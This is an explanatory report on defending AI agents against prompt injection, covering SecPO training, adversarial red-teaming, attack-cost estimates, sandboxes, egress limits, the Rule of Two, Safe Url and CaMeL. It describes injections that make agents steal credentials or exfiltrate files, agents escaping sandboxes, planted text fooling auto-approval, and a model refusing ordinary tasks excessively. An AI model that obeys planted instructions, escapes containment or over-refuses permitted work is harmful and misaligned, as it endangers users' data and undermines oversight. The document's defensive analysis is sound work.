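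**G = log P(good answer | attacked data) − log P(bad answer | attacked data)**

**G₀ = log P₀(good answer | clean data) − log P₀(bad answer | clean data)**

**SecPO loss = −log σ(β(G − G₀))**

G measures how strongly the model in training favors the good answer, and G₀ measures the same for the reference copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter β, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds to the gap between G and G₀. DPO uses the same formula but calculates G₀ from the attacked data.

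Suppose the model in training already prefers the good answer by 20. DPO measures G₀ on the attacked data, where the reference copy prefers the bad answer by 20, so G₀ is −20. The model is then 40 ahead of the reference copy, and the training signal falls to about 2 percent of its maximum. SecPO measures G₀ on the clean data, where the reference copy might prefer the good answer by 100. The model is then 80 behind, and the signal stays above 99 percent. Both methods push the model in the same direction on each example, but SecPO pushes harder on examples where the planted instruction changed the reference copy's preference most.

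SecPO also trains on stronger attacks than Meta-SecAlign, which inserts malicious instructions using a fixed template. For each SecPO example, an attacking model proposed eight injections, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the attacker used the scores to write eight more. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the best injection went into training. This is adversarial training, in which the attacks adapt to the model as it improves.

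The process took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, or about $860 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Generating the 19,157 examples also took about 4.6 million trial injections, which would add $4,600 if fees for the attacking and scoring models came to a tenth of a cent per injection. The researchers then reused the attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in seven hours on eight chips, which would cost under $200 at the same hourly price. They have published the attacks, so other developers can train on them without paying to generate their own.

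| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attack success* | | | |
| Simple text tasks, search with 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Simple text tasks, trained attacker with 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, search with 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, fixed attacks in 1,838 agent tasks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| *Ordinary tasks completed* | | | |
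| AgentDojo | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn (tasks that require replanning) | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

In the first test, adding the stronger attacks to Meta-SecAlign's training reduced the attack success rate from 93.7 to 60.9 percent, and the new formula brought it down to 13.3 percent. The average score on six tests of instruction-following, science and mathematics was 89.1 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without a defence.

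In the AgentDojo test, attacks succeeded in seven of only 80 cases, so the true success rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 17 percent. The utility tests are also too small to rule out a modest loss. AgentDyn has 60 tasks, so the five-point gap between Meta-SecAlign and SecPO is a difference of only three tasks. The researchers also did not report a test against human attackers, who had beaten every defence they faced in the earlier study.

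SecPO also requires the surrounding software to mark untrusted text for the model. The main experiments used models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The attacks that still worked often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

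### What the higher attack cost deters

In the AgentDojo test, a successful attack cost an average of $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign and $34.90 against SecPO. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the only additional attacks SecPO deters are those worth between the two amounts. An attack worth $5 was already unprofitable against Meta-SecAlign, and one worth $50 is still profitable against SecPO.

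But the averages leave out failed searches, which an attacker also pays for. SecPO withstood 73 of the 80 searches and Meta-SecAlign only 17. The table's full-cost estimates assume that every failed search used all 800 attempts, at the same average cost per attempt as the successful searches.

| Target | Cases broken | Average cost of a successful search | Estimated cost per success, including failures |
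|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no defence | 65 of 80 | $0.88 | $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 63 of 80 | $5.92 | $18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 7 of 80 | $34.90 | $1,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 80 | $8.64 | $340 |

Counting the cost of failed searches, SecPO newly deters attacks worth between about $18 and $1,300 to the attacker. The upper figure assumes an attacker who is slow to give up on a target. Four of the seven successful searches took 96 attempts or fewer, so an attacker who gave up on each target after 96 attempts would pay about $300 per success.

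Cheaper attacking models could lower the cost much further. Chen and colleagues estimate that with newer low-cost models, all 80 searches would cost less than $200 even if every one failed. If those models still broke seven cases, each success would cost less than $29. Several leading developers' models refused to help build such attacks, but some capable open models did not.

Here too, reusing an injection weakens the deterrent. Suppose an attacker spends $1,300 to find one that works, sends it to 10,000 similar agents and succeeds against one in five. Finding it then costs 65 cents per success, compared with about one cent if it had cost $18 to find. SecPO would deter a mass attack that was previously worthwhile only if each success were worth between about one cent and 65 cents. One in five may be too high, because the search tailored each injection to a single task. Even so, the extra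 cost mainly protects a company against attackers who have to find a new injection for it alone.

### Attacking and repairing the same system

Training a model on one set of attacks leaves it exposed to new ones. In December 2025, OpenAI described a continuous process for protecting the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that could test each injection in a simulator before submitting it. The simulator returned a full record of what the agent would have thought and done, which the attacker used to improve the injection.

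When the attacker found a new kind of injection that worked, OpenAI trained the agent against it, focusing on attacks that still succeeded, and released the updated agent to all Atlas users. Staff also used the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. The attacker found methods that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, and some of its attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI didn't publish success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

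*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, together with several defending models. The attacker was rewarded for successful injections, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing the original task. When a defender learned to resist one method, the attacker had to find another. Training against several defenders made the attacker adapt to each one's weaknesses instead of relying on a single trick.

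Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The researchers give no price, but few companies could afford it. Everyone who uses the protected model benefits from the developer's training, so other companies don't need to do their own. The developer has to keep paying for it as its products and the attacks on them change.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack plants text that imitates the model's reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, less than 4 percent of attempts succeeded. In Anthropic's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was similar for one attempt but much higher for 15.

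GPT-5.6 did less well on the strongest attacks and on kinds of task that OpenAI had left out of its training. In each of these groups, it resisted more than half of the attacks but at most 89 percent. Some of the apparent failures were grading errors. GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and much of the testing, so the results are weaker evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists methods that GPT-Red never discovered. Wallace and colleagues consider robustness "far from solved".

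Quick repairs can make a mass attack unprofitable by stopping it before the attacker recovers the cost of developing it. They help less against an attacker with one valuable target, who may need to succeed only once before the repair.

### What zero successes can establish

The best published results for prevention come from Anthropic's browser agents. According to VentureBeat, professional attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of Claude Opus 4.8's training. Without safeguards, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded. Safeguards reduced the rate to 0.5 percent, or about six of 1,290, and to zero when the model didn't reason before acting.

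Safeguards cut successful attacks by a factor of about 60 for browser agents but only about three for coding agents, where the success rate of single attempts fell from 7.03 to 2.09 percent. A company therefore can't assume that a result for one kind of agent applies to another.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. Without safeguards, the success rate was 3.7 percent, higher than the 0.93 percent for the smaller Sonnet 5. These are Anthropic's own figures. The drop from 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 3.7 percent for Opus 5 suggests that the model itself improved considerably, if the two tests were equally hard.

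A test with no successes limits how high the true rate is likely to be. If attacks work in a share p of scenarios, the chance of seeing none in n independent scenarios is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so by the usual 95 percent standard:

**highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of independent tests without a success**

For 129 scenarios, the limit is about 2.3 percent, so attacks might work in as many as one in 43 similar scenarios. If each scenario again allowed ten attempts and all 1,290 attempts were independent, the limit would be 0.23 percent per attempt. But attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so 129 is the safer number to use.

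Even at the lower limit, losses could be large. The company in the first worked example received 10,000 malicious emails a year and lost $2,000 per success. A success rate of 0.23 percent would mean 23 successes and $46,000 in losses a year, although ordinary criminals would probably succeed less often than the professionals in the test. Anthropic would need 1.5 million independent attempts without a success to rule out a rate of one in 500,000, at which the mass mailing in an earlier section broke even. The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, but an adaptive attacker will try to use different ones.

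The zero also measures containment, because only one of Opus 5's two safeguards scans incoming text for injections. The other blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out. If the second safeguard stopped an action that the model had already agreed to take, the injection had worked and containment limited the damage. The attack success rate with prevention alone is therefore between zero and 3.7 percent.

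VentureBeat points out that the 0.5 percent figure for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and that companies using the model through the API don't get these safeguards. A company that builds its own browser agent should start from the 31.5 percent figure and test any protection it adds.

Opus 5's resistance to attacks may also make it less useful. Chen and colleagues found that it completed 70 percent of ordinary AgentDyn tasks, compared with 83.3 percent for GPT-5.5, and that excessive refusals accounted for much of its lower score. On DTaP, attacks succeeded 2.2 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 20.8 percent against GPT-5.5, but while under attack Opus 5 completed 58.2 percent of users' tasks, compared with 71.2 percent for GPT-5.5.

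The AgentDyn gap is only eight tasks out of 60, or about 13 percentage points, but it could be expensive. If a company gave an agent 10,000 tasks a year and each uncompleted task cost $5 in staff time, the gap would cost about $6,700 a year. If each successful attack cost $2,000, the more cautious model would have to prevent more than three successful attacks a year to make up for that.

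## Limiting what a compromised agent can reach

Even the best prevention results leave some chance that an attack succeeds. But an attacker who controls everything a model writes still depends on the software that carries out the model's tool calls. That software, the operating system and the network determine which files a call can open and where it can send data, and their rules apply whether or not the model has been hijacked.

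Containment does not protect the model's answers. An attacker who controls the model can still give the user a false summary or recommend a malicious website, however tight the limits are.

### Sandboxes and virtual machines

Programs get access to files, memory and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A process sandbox is a set of rules that the kernel applies to one program, for example that it may write only to a certain folder. A container gives a program its own view of the computer's files and processes but still shares the kernel with the rest of the computer. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that one flaw in a shared kernel is enough for a program to escape. The tool gVisor reduces this risk by putting a substitute kernel between the container and the real kernel.

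A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, run by a program called a hypervisor. A microVM is a stripped-down VM that starts faster. An attacker who controls an agent inside any of these can run programs there, destroy the files and use any open connection. He can't reach the rest of the computer unless he finds a flaw or configuration mistake. To escape a VM, he has to break the hypervisor or exploit something the VM shares with the host, the computer it runs on.

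Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute tested how well containers hold AI models (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). They told each model to escape from a container and read a file outside it. Each of the 18 tasks had a known weakness, such as a careless setting or an unpatched kernel. Every container ran inside a VM, so an escape did no harm.

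GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped the sandbox in about half of their runs, and many runs cost around $1. They did well on weaknesses a professional could exploit within half an hour but never escaped at the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. Claude Mythos Preview, announced less than five months after Opus 4.5, had a token budget 40 times as large and escaped at least once in five runs on every task. It failed in 14 runs, about one in six, and each time the sandbox had stopped responding. In a real attack, a crash like that might alert the defender.

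The results show that a capable model can cheaply exploit an unpatched or carelessly configured container. In a prompt injection, the attacker doesn't even pay the dollar, because the hijacked agent runs at its owner's expense. The results don't show how often a patched and carefully configured container fails, because the researchers added the weaknesses deliberately and nobody was monitoring the containers. The study also didn't cover attacks on hypervisors. Marchand and colleagues consider ordinary containers insufficient by default, and cite advice from Britain's NCSC to treat a hypervisor as the bare minimum.

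### Files, networks and credentials

File-access limits determine which folders an agent can open. If a coding agent can open only one project folder, an attacker who takes it over can steal or wreck that project but can't reach the owner's tax returns in another folder. Read-only access prevents the attacker from wrecking the project, but they can still read all of it. Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent far more broadly if it can only read a database than if it can change live data.

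Egress control makes data theft harder by enforcing a rule, outside the model, on where a program may send data. If the rule blocks every outgoing connection, an attacker can read secret files but can't send them out. Few agents can work under such a strict rule, so companies usually write an allowlist of permitted destinations. The attacker then can't send files to his own server, but he can use any service on the list.

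Credentials can stay outside the agent's environment. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for Mac computers in which a proxy on the host adds the API key to each request after it leaves the sandbox. An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy and run up charges until they hit any spending cap. But the attacker can't copy the key, and so loses access when the owner shuts down the agent.

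Reversible actions limit damage to files. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that captures an agent's changes in a copy for the user to inspect. An attacker can change anything in that copy, but the changes become permanent only if the user accepts them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* applies a similar idea to company servers. Its rules stop an agent from deleting running services and require it to propose the deletion instead.

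Backups help when an agent needs to change files directly. Suppose ten people who each earn $50 an hour share a folder, and an attacker wipes it. With a nightly backup, they lose at most one eight-hour day each, or $4,000 of work. With an hourly backup, they lose at most $500. The agent must not be able to write to the backup, and somebody has to notice the damage before damaged files replace the good copies in the backup. A backup can't undo a leak, so it doesn't replace egress control.

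### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's May 2026 account of its products describes three ways of combining these measures. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. An attacker can't reach the user's computer from there, and his changes to the container's files disappear when the session ends, so he can't leave instructions in a file for the agent to load next time. However, Claude can't work directly in the user's folders.

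Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's computer. Originally, Claude could read files but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic later added a process sandbox, in which Claude can change files in the project folder without asking but has no network access by default.

Claude Cowork is a desktop assistant for office workers, who may not know what a command does. Anthropic therefore put it in a VM and let the user choose which folder it could see. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside the sandbox, so a persuasive injection or a careless click can cause a command to run outside it. The original Cowork had no component that could grant such an exception.

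| Design | Overhead | Demands on the user | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (claude.ai) | Starting a container | None | The container on Anthropic's servers |
| Sandbox with human approval (Claude Code) | Low | Has to understand commands | The project folder |
| Virtual machine (Cowork) | Starting a full VM | Chooses a folder but doesn't judge commands | The chosen folder, plus any services the user connects |

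The blast radius in the table is Anthropic's own assessment, and Anthropic may have underestimated it for Claude Code. The sandbox confines changes to the project folder, but Anthropic doesn't mention a similar limit on reading files. If the user approves a network connection, an attacker may be able to send out files from elsewhere on the computer.

Cowork's VM also made the product less reliable, because Claude stopped working whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the software that runs the agent outside the VM and kept only code execution inside, so Claude could still help the user fix the problem. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still restricts the code Claude runs. Anthropic also moved local connectors, which link Claude to other programs, onto the host. Administrators now have to decide whether to trust each connector, as they would with any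 other software.

### Approval fatigue

Users approved roughly 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. This rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since a careful user would approve 93 percent of prompts if that many were harmless. But if a tired user approves 93 percent of prompts at random, an attack that needs three approvals gets through about 80 percent of the time.

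Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch for signs that the agent has gone off track instead of checking every step. Anthropic expects this kind of monitoring to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and users run several agents at once.

Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use. This figure directly measures convenience, not security. Fewer prompts may lead people to read each one more carefully, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they did.

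Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a model approves commands for the user. It blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands, so an agent that runs 200 of them has a 55 percent chance of at least one unnecessary interruption. It misses about 17 percent of "overeager" actions, in which Claude does more than the user wanted. An attacker may succeed more often than that because he can write text to mislead the approving model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the AI Now Institute used planted text to make Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex automatically approve a malicious program. Anthropic recommends adding auto mode to a sandbox rather than replacing the sandbox with it.

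### Stolen credentials in 24 of 25 runs

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested whether an employee could be tricked into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The researcher emailed the employee a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The sample is small, but the true success rate is probably at least 80 percent.

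Claude is much better at resisting instructions hidden in a web page or email than instructions from the user, whom it is supposed to obey. Here the instructions came from the user, so a filter looking for actions the user hadn't requested would not have flagged anything. Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. A permission prompt would also have been a weak defence, because the employee already believed the task was legitimate.

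Limits on Claude's environment would have worked because they don't depend on anyone's intentions. If the credentials had been outside the folders Claude could read, it would have had no credentials to send. If egress control had blocked the outside address, Claude could have read the credentials but not sent them. Credentials that expired quickly would have reduced the damage but not prevented the theft.

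After the exercise, staff shared the malicious prompt on Slack to discuss it. Somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack and might follow the prompt. Anthropic added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What a permitted destination allows

Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to run the model. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported in January that outside researchers had shown this was enough to steal files. A malicious document in the user's folder got Claude to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The egress filter let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

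Anthropic had treated the list as a set of safe addresses, and it now thinks of each entry as a grant of capabilities. Allowing a destination allows everything an agent can do there, including things unrelated to its task. The first row below comes from the Cowork case, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Permitted destination | Why the agent needs it | What else it may allow |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider's API | To run the model | Uploading files to somebody else's account |
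| A code-hosting site | To download software | Publishing the company's code |
| The company's mail server | To send reports to staff | Sending documents to strangers |

Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the VM's own session token. The attacker's key no longer works, even though the destination is still on the list. A similar risk remains wherever a rule checks only the address. SideKernel has a mode that blocks every connection except the one to Anthropic's API, and preventing theft in that mode also depends on controlling whose account the agent can use. A rule can also restrict the type of request, for example by allowing downloads but not uploads. *Sandlock* points out that common sandboxing tools have no built-in way to do this.

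Lists of permitted commands have the same weakness. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes how Codex treated a command as safe because of its name, although some of the command's options could cause harm. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

Even a well-chosen list fails if the filter doesn't enforce it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in Claude Code's network filter. The first caused a setting meant to block all traffic to allow all of it. Anthropic fixed it in November 2025, about five weeks after the sandbox's general release. The second let a disguised address pass as a permitted one until the spring of 2026. Anthropic says it had found and fixed the second flaw before an outside researcher reported it. The researcher complained that users received no warning about the first flaw, so they couldn't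 have known their sandbox was effectively off.

Other companies' products have had comparable problems. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that let agents send data outside the approved network. Docker Sandboxes kept API keys outside the microVM, but a compromised add-on could make the host's proxy send them to unapproved destinations. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that the Docker flaw affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI and GitHub, and that Docker released a fix in November 2026. No one has confirmed that attackers exploited the flaw widely.

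### Ways around the sandbox

Some attacks take effect before the limits do. When a programmer opens a project in Claude Code, the program asks whether to trust the folder. Claude Code used to read the project's settings before asking, and those settings could contain commands that ran immediately. An attacker could therefore run code on the computer of anyone who opened the project, even someone who would have refused to trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before it processes project settings.

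Some attacks take effect after the agent has finished. Cohen and colleagues at the security company Pillar tested the AI programming tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on that file, so the agent didn't have to break out of the sandbox itself. The damage can therefore reach anything on the computer that trusts the agent's files. Vendors have fixed five of the seven problems Pillar describes, while Google considered the two in Antigravity difficult to exploit. Pillar sells software to monitor this weakness, but the fixes suggest that the vendors took most of its findings seriously.

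In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI escaped from the virtual machine (VM) used by Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Anthropic had written in May that the VM could access only the user's chosen folder and a Claude settings folder. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the VM was connected to the Mac's entire file system, but only the VM's administrator account was supposed to be able to use that connection. The researchers used a flaw in the VM's Linux kernel to gain administrator rights and could then read and change files across the Mac, including stored credentials. They estimated that the problem had exposed about 500,000 users.

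Techzine reports that a patch for the kernel flaw had been available since mid-June, so prompt updates might have stopped this attack. A safer design would have connected only the chosen folder, so that even an attacker with administrator access could reach nothing else. Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix, but later versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default. Users who choose to run it locally may still be exposed. SOCRadar found no confirmed case of criminals using the technique.

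Anthropic concluded in May that established tools such as hypervisors had held up well and that its own additions had failed. The July escape partly supports this, because the hypervisor held and the researchers got out through the shared file system. But they also needed a flaw in Linux, which is very well-established software. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account because sandbox makers rarely document their products well enough for outsiders to judge them. The escape shows that even a sandbox documented in detail needs independent testing.

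Isolation can also hide an attack. Many companies install security software that monitors the programs on employees' computers, but it can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's VM. If an attacker hijacks Claude there, the software detects only a VM running normally. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which helps an investigation but may be too late to stop a theft that takes a minute. A VM may therefore reduce the damage an attacker can do but also give him more time before he is detected.

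Even a leading AI developer can fail to contain its agents. Prasakis cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox through a chain of vulnerabilities and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### What isolation costs

Isolation usually adds little computing overhead. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection in a healthcare system, where the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files in sequence took 20 to 40 percent longer, but this had little effect on the agents' response times. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) found that a container needed about 200 megabytes of memory at its peak, and that 512 containers running at once used only 5 percent of a large server's memory.

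Starting a new sandbox can take longer than the work done inside it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the startup time of one commercial microVM at under 200 milliseconds, which is short compared with a model's response but could be four times as long as a 50-millisecond program takes to run. An agent that keeps the same microVM for a whole session waits for startup only once, but any changes an attacker makes also last for the session.

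Loading the software and data a program needs can add further delay. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced this delay by preparing a set of small sandbox images with different packages already loaded. Compared with existing methods, this made startup 3 to 22 times faster and cut total running time by 23 to 70 percent. Much of the delay people attribute to isolation may therefore come from poor preparation.

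The time people spend maintaining a sandbox probably costs more than the delay it adds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability. Suppose a sandbox adds 200 milliseconds to each of 500 program runs a day. That delays the agent by 100 seconds a day, which its owner may never notice. But if the owner is paid $50 an hour and spends ten minutes a week fixing the configuration, that time costs about $430 a year.

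Prasakis asked people who use coding agents about these difficulties in an informal online survey. Of 68 users, 26 currently ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never tried one. Among the 33 who had used a sandbox, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 disliked having to set up their tools again and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

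About 60 percent of respondents without a sandbox had never considered using one, and 26 percent thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's professional and university contacts, and a third worked in security, so sandboxes may be even less common among other users. Vendors could get many non-users to run a sandbox by turning it on by default, as long as it didn't interrupt their work so often that they turned it off.

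## Keeping untrusted text away from consequential actions

A sandbox doesn't help much when the dangerous action is part of the agent's job. An email assistant has to read its owner's mail and send replies, so it needs both access to private documents and a way to send them out. Several designs limit what planted text can cause even if it fools the model, which makes them a form of containment. Benchmarks count a blocked action as a failed attack even if the model was fooled, so the success rates below reflect both the model's resistance and the effect of the design.

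### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three, because it can read its owner's private inbox, anyone can put text in that inbox by sending an email, and the assistant can send what it finds to any address.

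Removing an agent's ability to send messages may not be enough, because it can also pass data to an outside server by loading an image or offering its owner a link. Willison advises people who combine tools from different makers to avoid having all three capabilities at once, since no vendor can protect a combination that the user put together. He doesn't think detection products solve the problem, because a filter that catches 95 percent of attacks would be considered inadequate in web security.

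Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties unless a person approves its actions or some other reliable check is in place:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. Meta gives three ways to apply it to an email assistant, and each has a drawback for the owner.

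| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from strangers |
| B | Runs in a test environment without private data | Nearly all of its usefulness |
| C | Sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after the owner has checked the draft | Time spent checking drafts |

Restricting C is probably the most practical choice, because the assistant can still summarise everything. If the owner earns $50 an hour and spends 15 seconds checking each of 20 drafts a day, the checks cost about $1,000 a year. Approval fatigue also makes the checks less reliable, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Removing A has a different weakness, because a friend's account can be hijacked or the friend can forward a malicious email.

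An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then gain access to internal systems once it can no longer communicate with the outside. The switch has to be one-way, because any planted text the agent read on the web is still in its context window.

### Attacks that need only two properties

Ariel Fogel, who contributes to the security project OWASP, objects that research has already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't say which research he meant, but examples are easy to construct. An assistant with A and B can't send anything, but a planted email could make it tell its owner that a supplier has changed bank accounts, so that the owner pays the thief.

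Willison made a similar objection to the pair A and C, which Meta's original diagram labelled "safe". He wrote in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. It could, for example, post spam from its owner's account. An agent with only B and C can also do harm if the attacker reaches it through its user. In Anthropic's test, an employee ran a malicious prompt himself, and a developer applying the rule would normally trust that prompt because it came from an employee.

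Defenders of the rule can reply that Meta never claimed it would stop these attacks, only that it would prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection. Meta explicitly excludes false information in an agent's answers from that claim, and it presents the rule as a supplement to older principles, such as giving a program no more access than it needs. Defenders can also argue that some attacks that appear to involve only two of the properties involve all three. An agent that can wreck a company's database has access to a sensitive system, even if it can't read private data. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to apply, because the developer must first decide which systems are sensitive.

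The disagreement is therefore fairly small. Fogel calls both ideas "helpful heuristics for reducing blast radius". His objection matters most to a company that would assume an agent with two properties needs no other protection.

### OpenAI's check on outgoing links

OpenAI uses a related method called source–sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an incoming email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message. An attacker needs both, so a developer can look for every path from a source to a sink and add a check to each one. The analysis is more fine-grained than the Rule of Two because it applies to each action instead of the whole agent.

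Developers can easily overlook links as a sink. A web address can contain data as well as a destination, and websites usually record every address that visitors request. An attacker could plant instructions for an assistant to load an image from the attacker's site, using an address that ends in the owner's phone number. The attacker could then read the number in the site's log, and the owner may not notice.

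*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes OpenAI's defence, Safe Url. A crawler records public web addresses without access to any user's conversations. Before an agent loads an address automatically, the software checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain the owner's phone number, so the agent can load it. If the address isn't in the index, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open it.

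OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites too weak, because a trusted site can redirect the agent to an untrusted one. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that users might click through them. The index omits sites whose owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, so OpenAI asks the user to confirm every link to those sites.

By March 2026, the Safe Url check covered page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. OpenAI says that most attempts to steal information from a ChatGPT conversation fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url is for cases where the attacker persuades the model to comply.

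Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement but notes that small leaks remain possible, because the agent's choice of which public pages to visit can carry information. Safe Url also doesn't check whether a page's content is true. It covers only leaks through URLs, so an assistant that can send email needs a separate check on outgoing mail.

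### How CaMeL carries out one request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example in which an assistant has to find Bob's email address in a team's messages and tell him when a meeting starts.

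A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the messages. It writes a plan as a short program:

1. Read the messages in the "general" channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program. If an attacker has posted a message telling AI assistants to send him the team's files, the instruction has no effect, because the privileged model never reads the message and the program has no step that sends files.

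In step 2, the interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can return only the type of value the program specifies, here an email address. But if the attacker posts a message giving his own address as Bob's new one, the model may return that address instead of Bob's.

CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from messages that anyone in the channel could have written, so its label marks it as untrusted. The words "Meeting at 3pm" came from the plan, so they are trusted. A value computed from several others inherits their restrictions, so copying the address into a new variable doesn't make it trusted.

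Before step 3, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop the message to the attacker. It would also stop the message if the address really were Bob's, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The user would then have to supply or approve the address. Much of the burden of these designs comes from harmless actions like this one that depend on untrusted data.

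### How FIDES differs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also uses labels and policies but doesn't require the model to plan everything in advance. As in the usual agent loop, the model makes one tool call, sees the result and chooses the next. If a result is less trusted than what the model has already read, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a name for it. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the hidden text.

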